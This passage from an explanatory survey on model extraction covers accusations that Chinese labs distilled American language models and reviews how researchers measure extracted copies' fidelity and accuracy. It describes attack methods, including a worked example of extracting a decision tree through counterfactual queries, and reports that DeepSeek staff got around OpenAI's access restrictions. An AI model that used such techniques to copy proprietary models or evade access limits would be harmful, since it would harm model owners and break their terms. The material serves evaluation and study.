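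The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The agencies say the company distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the original R1, the model that surprised people, came out in January 2025 and can't have been trained on replies from GPT-5. The list for Moonshot is weak for a different reason, because it includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

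The agencies' argument about cost is stronger. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. A lab that learns from another's model avoids some of the expense of finding out what good training data looks like, regardless of how much the copying raises its scores.

Traffic records contain no information about fidelity, because they show only the victim's side. Anyone who can query both models could measure fidelity, but the result wouldn't show whether one had copied the other. The October benchmark used the large Qwen model as the victim and tested a method that tries to identify copies by their answers to 508 multiple-choice questions.

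| Model | Answers that matched the victim's |
|---|---|
| Small Qwen model before extraction | 27.8% |
| The same model after SeqKD | 25.2% |
| The same model after SODA | 25.4% |
| The same model after QEDKS | 46.7% |
| Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, not a copy | 36.0% |
| Qwen's own conversational version of the small model, not a copy | 70.5% |

Two of the three copies matched the victim less often than the model they had started from did. The best match was a model that the attacker had not modified, made by the same developer as the victim. An investigator relying on similarity would therefore have identified the wrong model as a copy. Statistical marks that an owner hides in its model's replies could in principle give better evidence, but in the benchmark they often did not carry over to the copies.

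### Replies and doubts

China's government rejected the accusations against Moonshot and insisted that the country's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). CyberScoop asked Moonshot about OpenAI's report but had not received a reply when it published its story.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in exchanges with reviewers that accompanied the R1 paper's publication in *Nature* in September 2025. It said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contain text written by AI. This makes copying harder to prove. People have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT's replies online, so a model can learn to sound like ChatGPT, or even to call itself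 ChatGPT, without its developer sending OpenAI any requests. Training on web pages doesn't explain the traffic that Anthropic later reported, which is a different kind of evidence.

Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several outside researchers have also questioned the US claims, citing a lack of evidence, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can copy training data and still design a better model to train on it. OpenAI's September report faces the same objection about evidence. CyberScoop found no technical grounds in it for naming Moonshot, and OpenAI declined to give more details "for security reasons". Anthropic described the kinds of evidence behind its attributions, but not in enough detail for outsiders to check them.

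An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, takes the opposing view that the accusations explain the puzzling efficiency that Chinese models appear to have. It argues that engineering alone doesn't account for this efficiency, and cites the three campaigns that Anthropic described and OpenAI's statement to a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The inference is reasonable if it means only that engineering wasn't the whole explanation. The disclosures make it very likely that several labs used American models' replies, but they don't show whether this saved the labs a few weeks or a year.

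Observers also disagree about how unusual this copying is. *The distillation panic*, a post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls distillation an industry standard and says that using closed commercial models for it has always been a grey area. Ai2, the research institute where Lambert helps build open models, trained its Olmo models on outputs from a mix of open and closed models. Nvidia trained its latest Nemotron models largely on outputs from Chinese open models, and Elon Musk's xAI turned out to have been distilling from OpenAI's models.

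In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April, Toner (2026) described the breach alleged by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as contractual, because their terms of service forbid using their models to train competitors. This is a narrower complaint than theft, and a company can break those terms even if its model does not end up resembling the victim model and the copied replies do not benefit it.

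## Reviews of how success is measured

Researchers score copied models in so many ways that few published results are comparable. In a 2025 review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues found that accuracy, fidelity and transferability were each missing from the results of at least one paper.

### What papers report

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, an experimental paper from largely the same team, Oliynyk and colleagues list 44 papers in a table. Of these, 26 report accuracy but not fidelity, six report fidelity but not accuracy, and 12 report both. Most of the papers therefore give no overall figure for how often the copy agreed with the victim.

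The review recommends reporting the copy's accuracy and fidelity along with the victim's accuracy. A copy with 85% accuracy is nearly as accurate as a victim with 87% but much less accurate than one with 97%.

The victim's accuracy, the copy's accuracy and the copy's fidelity may not be enough to determine how many of the victim's errors the copy repeats. Suppose victim and copy are each 90% accurate and agree on 90% of inputs. With two classes, both must be right on 85% of inputs, so the copy repeats exactly half of the victim's errors. With ten classes, it could repeat anywhere from none to half of them, because two models that are both wrong can give different answers. Subtracting joint accuracy, the share of inputs that both models get right, from fidelity gives the share of inputs on which the copy repeats an error. Calculating joint accuracy takes no extra queries if accuracy and fidelity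 were measured on the same test set.

### Why few papers share a setting

The review sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. The copy can have the same architecture as the victim or a different one. The attacker's images can come from the victim's own kind of data, from similar data, from unrelated data, or from no real data. The victim can return labels, probabilities, or explanations such as gradients. That makes 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 settings, six of which contain no papers. The most popular setting, with a different architecture, unrelated images and labels only, contains at most 11 papers, two of which don't make the architecture clear.

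Oliynyk and colleagues argue that, in principle, two attacks can be meaningfully compared only within one setting. This seems too strict. If an attack that requires less knowledge gets higher fidelity on the same victim and test images, it is the better attack. *Attackers Can Do Better* itself makes this kind of comparison, reporting that its attacks beat earlier ones that assumed more knowledge.

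The sorting also ignores pretraining, which makes it too loose, because pretraining can change a copy's accuracy and the errors it repeats. The reviewers had little choice, since only 18 of the 47 papers report whether the copy was pretrained and only seven report this for the victim. The data categories are also unclear, because some authors use "data-free" to mean that an attack uses no real images at all, while others mean only that the copy never trains on them, even if an image generator did.

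The victim models are also very similar. All but two of the papers used handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, which all consist of small pictures in ten classes. Only eight used CIFAR-100. A finding that holds across the literature may therefore hold only for easy image tasks.

Query counts can also mislead, because papers often report the budget they allowed, and an attack with a budget of 50,000 queries may have stopped improving after 20,000. *SoK* recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each attack needs to reach the same fidelity. In its example, two attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier both produced copies with 81.13% accuracy, but one needed 20 million queries and the other, which also used gradients, needed 2.5 million.

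### One copy, two test sets

Tramèr and colleagues tested their copies of a small neural network both on census records like the network's training data and on points spread evenly over the input space.

| Queries used to make the copy | Agreement on census records | Agreement on evenly spread points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
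| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The copy made with the fewest queries disagreed with the victim model three times as often on the evenly spread points as on the census records. The difference disappeared with enough queries, so the choice of test set mattered mostly for the weaker copies of this victim.

A small decision tree shows how a copy can pass one test perfectly and fail the other. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's age, from 0 to 100, and years in their current job, from 0 to 50:

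- If the applicant has been in the job for two years or less, refuse.
- Otherwise, if the applicant's age is 10 or less, refuse.
- Otherwise, approve.

The owner added the second rule to catch typing errors. An attacker who queries the model with real applications, all from adults, never triggers this rule and so builds a copy with only the first. The copy agrees with the victim on every real application. But if someone aged 40 types "4" by mistake, the victim refuses the loan and the copy approves it.

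Evenly spread test points would reveal the missing branch. The branch covers 10% of the age range and 96% of the years-in-job range, so the two models disagree on 9.6% of the input space, or about 960 of 10,000 points. Such a test can still miss very small branches, and each extra condition makes a branch smaller.

### Proof instead of sampling

An attacker who copies a decision tree can sometimes prove that the copy matches the original, instead of estimating the match from sampled inputs. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) does this using services that explain their decisions with counterfactuals, the nearest inputs that would get a different answer. For a refused applicant, the counterfactual might be the same person with slightly longer time in the job.

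Their attack first queries the centre of the input space, which in the lender's case is an applicant aged 50 with 25 years in the job. The victim model approves this applicant, and the nearest refusal is at two years in the job, so the attacker divides the space there. The attacker then queries the centre of each part and requests the nearest counterfactual within that part. The part with two years or less has none, so every applicant in it is refused. In the other part, the nearest refusal is at age 10. The attacker divides that part there and finds no counterfactual in either piece. After these five queries, the attacker has the whole function, including the age rule, which no real applicant triggers.

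This certifies functional equivalence, which no fidelity score can do. But the guarantee holds only if the service always finds the nearest counterfactual within whatever region the attacker names. If a rough search missed one, the attacker would wrongly treat a region as settled.

Khouna and colleagues also measured fidelity, on 3,000 evenly spread points and on ordinary test data, for attacks on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The two measures differed by at most two percentage points, and in that case the copies had 98% agreement on ordinary data and 100% on evenly spread points. Evenly spread points are therefore not always the harder test. A forest probably makes most of its splits where the training data lie, so evenly spread points often land in large regions that are easy to copy.

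They account for the victim's complexity by dividing the number of queries the attack makes by the minimum that someone who already knew the tree would need to confirm it. For a tree with *n* thresholds, this minimum is at least 2*n* + 1, so the lender's tree, with two thresholds, needs at least five queries. In the worst case, a tree with ten thresholds on each of two features takes 241 queries to extract and 41 to confirm, a ratio of about six. They prove that no attack that works by repeatedly dividing the input space can guarantee a lower ratio.

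### What perfect agreement proves

Most attackers can only test a sample. Suppose a copy disagrees with its victim on a share *p* of inputs. The chance that *n* random inputs show no disagreement at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest disagreement rate that a perfect score leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A copy that matches the original model on 10,000 random inputs could still disagree with it on up to about 0.03% of inputs. For a service that answers a million queries a day, that is up to 300 different answers daily. With the 3,000 points that Khouna and colleagues used, the limit is 0.1%. An attacker using only random tests would need about three billion queries, with no disagreements, to show that a copy disagrees on at most one input in a billion.

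The limit applies only to the distribution that the test inputs came from. Even if the copy of the lender's tree scored perfectly on a million applications from adults, that result would not show how the copy handles an age of 4.

The attacker must also not have used the test inputs to build or choose the copy. If the attacker makes 20 copies and keeps the one with the best score, any of the 20 could have scored well by luck. To keep 95% confidence, each copy has to pass a test with a 0.25% error rate, which doubles the limit for 10,000 inputs to about 0.06%.

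A narrow confidence limit describes only one copy, and repeating the attack may produce a rather different copy. In Moshruba and Parsa's experiments on spiking networks, agreement on random noise varied by up to 18 percentage points between runs of the same attack. Testing one copy on more inputs doesn't reduce this variation, so a claim about an attack needs results from several runs.

### How attackers misjudge their own copies

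An attacker usually doesn't have the victim's test data, so they have to judge a copy on their own data. To measure how misleading this can be, Oliynyk and colleagues copied CIFAR-10 classifiers using either synthetic pictures from an image generator or photographs from the harder CINIC-10 dataset. Each time, they held back 5,000 of the attacker's images as a validation set and compared the copy's scores on those images with its scores on the real CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows accuracy, then fidelity, for ResNet-18 copies of the SimpleNet victim.

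| Attacker's images | Queries | Attacker's validation set | Real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 93.18% / 88.66% | 66.20% / 65.86% |
| Synthetic | 45,000 | 93.34% / 90.80% | 78.88% / 78.78% |
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 61.22% / 66.28% | 68.60% / 68.76% |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 67.24% / 76.02% | 87.59% / 87.83% |

Across all three victims, copies trained on synthetic pictures were 93% to 98% accurate on the attacker's validation set but only 66% to 79% accurate on real test images. The synthetic pictures were evidently too easy. Measuring fidelity instead of accuracy doesn't remove the gap. For the pretrained victim, copies made with 45,000 synthetic pictures had a fidelity of 97.50% on the validation set and 74.00% on the test images.

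Validation accuracy was also a poor predictor of whether more queries would improve test accuracy. In the table, raising the number of synthetic queries from 1,000 to 45,000 hardly changed validation accuracy, but test accuracy rose by almost 13 points. An attacker relying on validation accuracy would have stopped too early. With the pretrained victim, going from 5,000 to 20,000 queries raised validation accuracy from 96.92% to 97.58%, while test accuracy fell from 71.97% to 69.01%.

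Attackers with CINIC-10 had the opposite problem. After 45,000 queries, the copy in the table was 20 points more accurate on the real test images than on the attacker's own test images. The fidelity gap was smaller, at 12 points, probably partly because the victim makes more mistakes on CINIC-10, and copying those mistakes lowers accuracy but raises fidelity.

Each of these validation scores was accurate for the data it came from. If the attacker planned to use the copy on photographs like those in CINIC-10, the lower score would be the right one. An attacker with synthetic data could find the problem by querying the victim on a few hundred real photographs. With 400 photographs, a measured fidelity of 74% would have a margin of error of about four points, small enough to distinguish it from 97%. Those queries should count towards the attack's total, as the review recommends for any validation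 set that the victim labels.

### Victims that answer partly at random

Some victim models give different answers to the same input, so no copy can always agree with them. If a victim labels a picture "shirt" 70% of the time and "coat" 30% of the time, a copy can agree with it at most 70% of the time, by always answering "shirt".

Moshruba and Parsa average this maximum over many inputs and call the result the victim's output consistency. They estimated it for their spiking networks by querying them 25 times with each input and counting how often the most common label came up.

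| Victim's task | Consistency on test images | Consistency on random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.7% | 63.6% |
| Clothing | 95.9% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 80.9% | 54.7% |

A copy can score low because its ceiling is low. In one attack on the digit classifiers, copies agreed with the spiking network on 37.8% of noise images, compared with 60.0% for an ordinary network. But the spiking network's ceiling was 63.6%, so its copies reached about 59% of the maximum possible agreement, about the same share as the ordinary network's copies. Averaged over four attacks and three datasets, adjusting for the ceiling cut the spiking networks' apparent advantage on noise images from 19 percentage points to four.

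On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, copies of the spiking network agreed with it on at most 38% of images. This is far below the ceiling of 80.9%, so the copies were poor, and randomness alone doesn't explain their low scores.

The estimate is a little too high when several labels are about equally likely. If a victim returned one of two labels at random with equal probability, the true ceiling would be 50%, but the more common label in 25 tries would appear 58% of the time on average.

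The consistency of a model's own outputs limits how often a copy can agree with it, but does not show whether the two are functionally equivalent. When outputs vary, as a language model's replies do, finding the more exact of two copies requires comparing their output probabilities with the original's.

### Many copies with the same fidelity

The chest X-ray experiment in the June 2026 study by Baltz and colleagues showed that equally faithful copies can treat the same person differently. The study also included three tasks in which models used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, had a job, or had lived in the same home a year earlier.

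For each task they extracted one copy per attack and again made variants using dropout, which randomly switches off units. They made 5,000 variants at each of ten dropout rates, from 1% to 10%. With Knockoff Nets, an attack that learns which inputs are worth querying, fidelity stayed above 91% on all three tasks. Yet across the sets of variants from both attacks, 20% to 100% of people got conflicting predictions.

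That range sounds alarming, but it describes the worst case over a whole set. The study calls it ambiguity and also reports a second measure, discrepancy:

- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction changes in *at least one* variant.
- Discrepancy is the share of people whose prediction changes in the *single most different* variant.

The two can be very far apart, as the results for dropout rates up to 3% show.

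| Prediction | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| Has a job | 28–65% | 3.8–5% |
| Same home as a year ago | 40–100% | Close to 0% |

In the last row, up to 100% of people had a prediction that changed in at least one variant, although no single variant changed more than a tiny share of predictions. With 5,000 variants, ambiguity would reach 100% if each variant changed the predictions of a different 0.02% of people.

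Ambiguity also rises with the number of variants. Suppose each variant has an independent 0.1% chance of changing a given person's prediction. With 500 variants, about 39% of people would see at least one change, and with 5,000 about 99% would, even though each variant is just as faithful. The study used only 500 variants per dropout rate for its language task, which was to classify the sentiment of financial text, so those ambiguity figures aren't directly comparable with the census ones.

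An attacker also wouldn't normally use these dropout variants, but would deploy the original copy with every unit switched on. Dropout is a substitute for repeating the extraction that takes less computation. Baltz and colleagues call their results conservative because many other near-equal copies exist that dropout doesn't reach. That is a fair point about how varied the possible copies are, but it doesn't show how likely any one copy is to give a particular person a different prediction. To measure that, researchers could repeat the extraction with different random starts and report how often each person's prediction changes.

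The study's main conclusion is that a high-fidelity copy isn't necessarily interchangeable with its victim. That conclusion doesn't depend on ambiguity, because a copy with 91% fidelity already gives 9% of people a different answer from the victim's.

Fairness between white and Black people varied more among the variants for income and employment than for staying in the same home. High overall fidelity can't rule out such differences, especially for a small group. If a copy disagrees with the victim on a share *d* of all people, and a group makes up a share *g* of the population, the group's rate of positive predictions can change by as much as

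*d*/*g*

With 95% fidelity and a group that makes up 10% of the population, that is 0.05/0.10, or 50 percentage points. This extreme case requires every disagreement to fall within the group and go in the same direction. Measuring fidelity separately for each group would show whether the disagreements were concentrated in one of them.

### What to report for each goal

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that papers report what the victim model returned, what data the attacker had, whether either model was pretrained, and how many queries the attack used, including those for validation. Readers need these details whatever the attacker's goal. They also recommend leaving any standard test set unchanged so that later papers can use the same one. Results should cover several independent runs and, if the copy is meant for making adversarial examples, include its transferability at a stated limit.

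| Goal | What to report | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | The copy's and the victim's accuracy on the real inputs the copy is meant for | Accuracy of the same kind of model trained without the victim's answers |
| Fidelity | Agreement on a named distribution; joint accuracy; agreement within each group that matters; output consistency if the victim is random | Agreement of a similar model that never queried the victim |
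| Functional equivalence | The set of inputs covered; the tolerances; disagreements on both realistic and evenly spread inputs, with a confidence limit | Recovered weights compared with the true ones after alignment, or a proof that covers every region |
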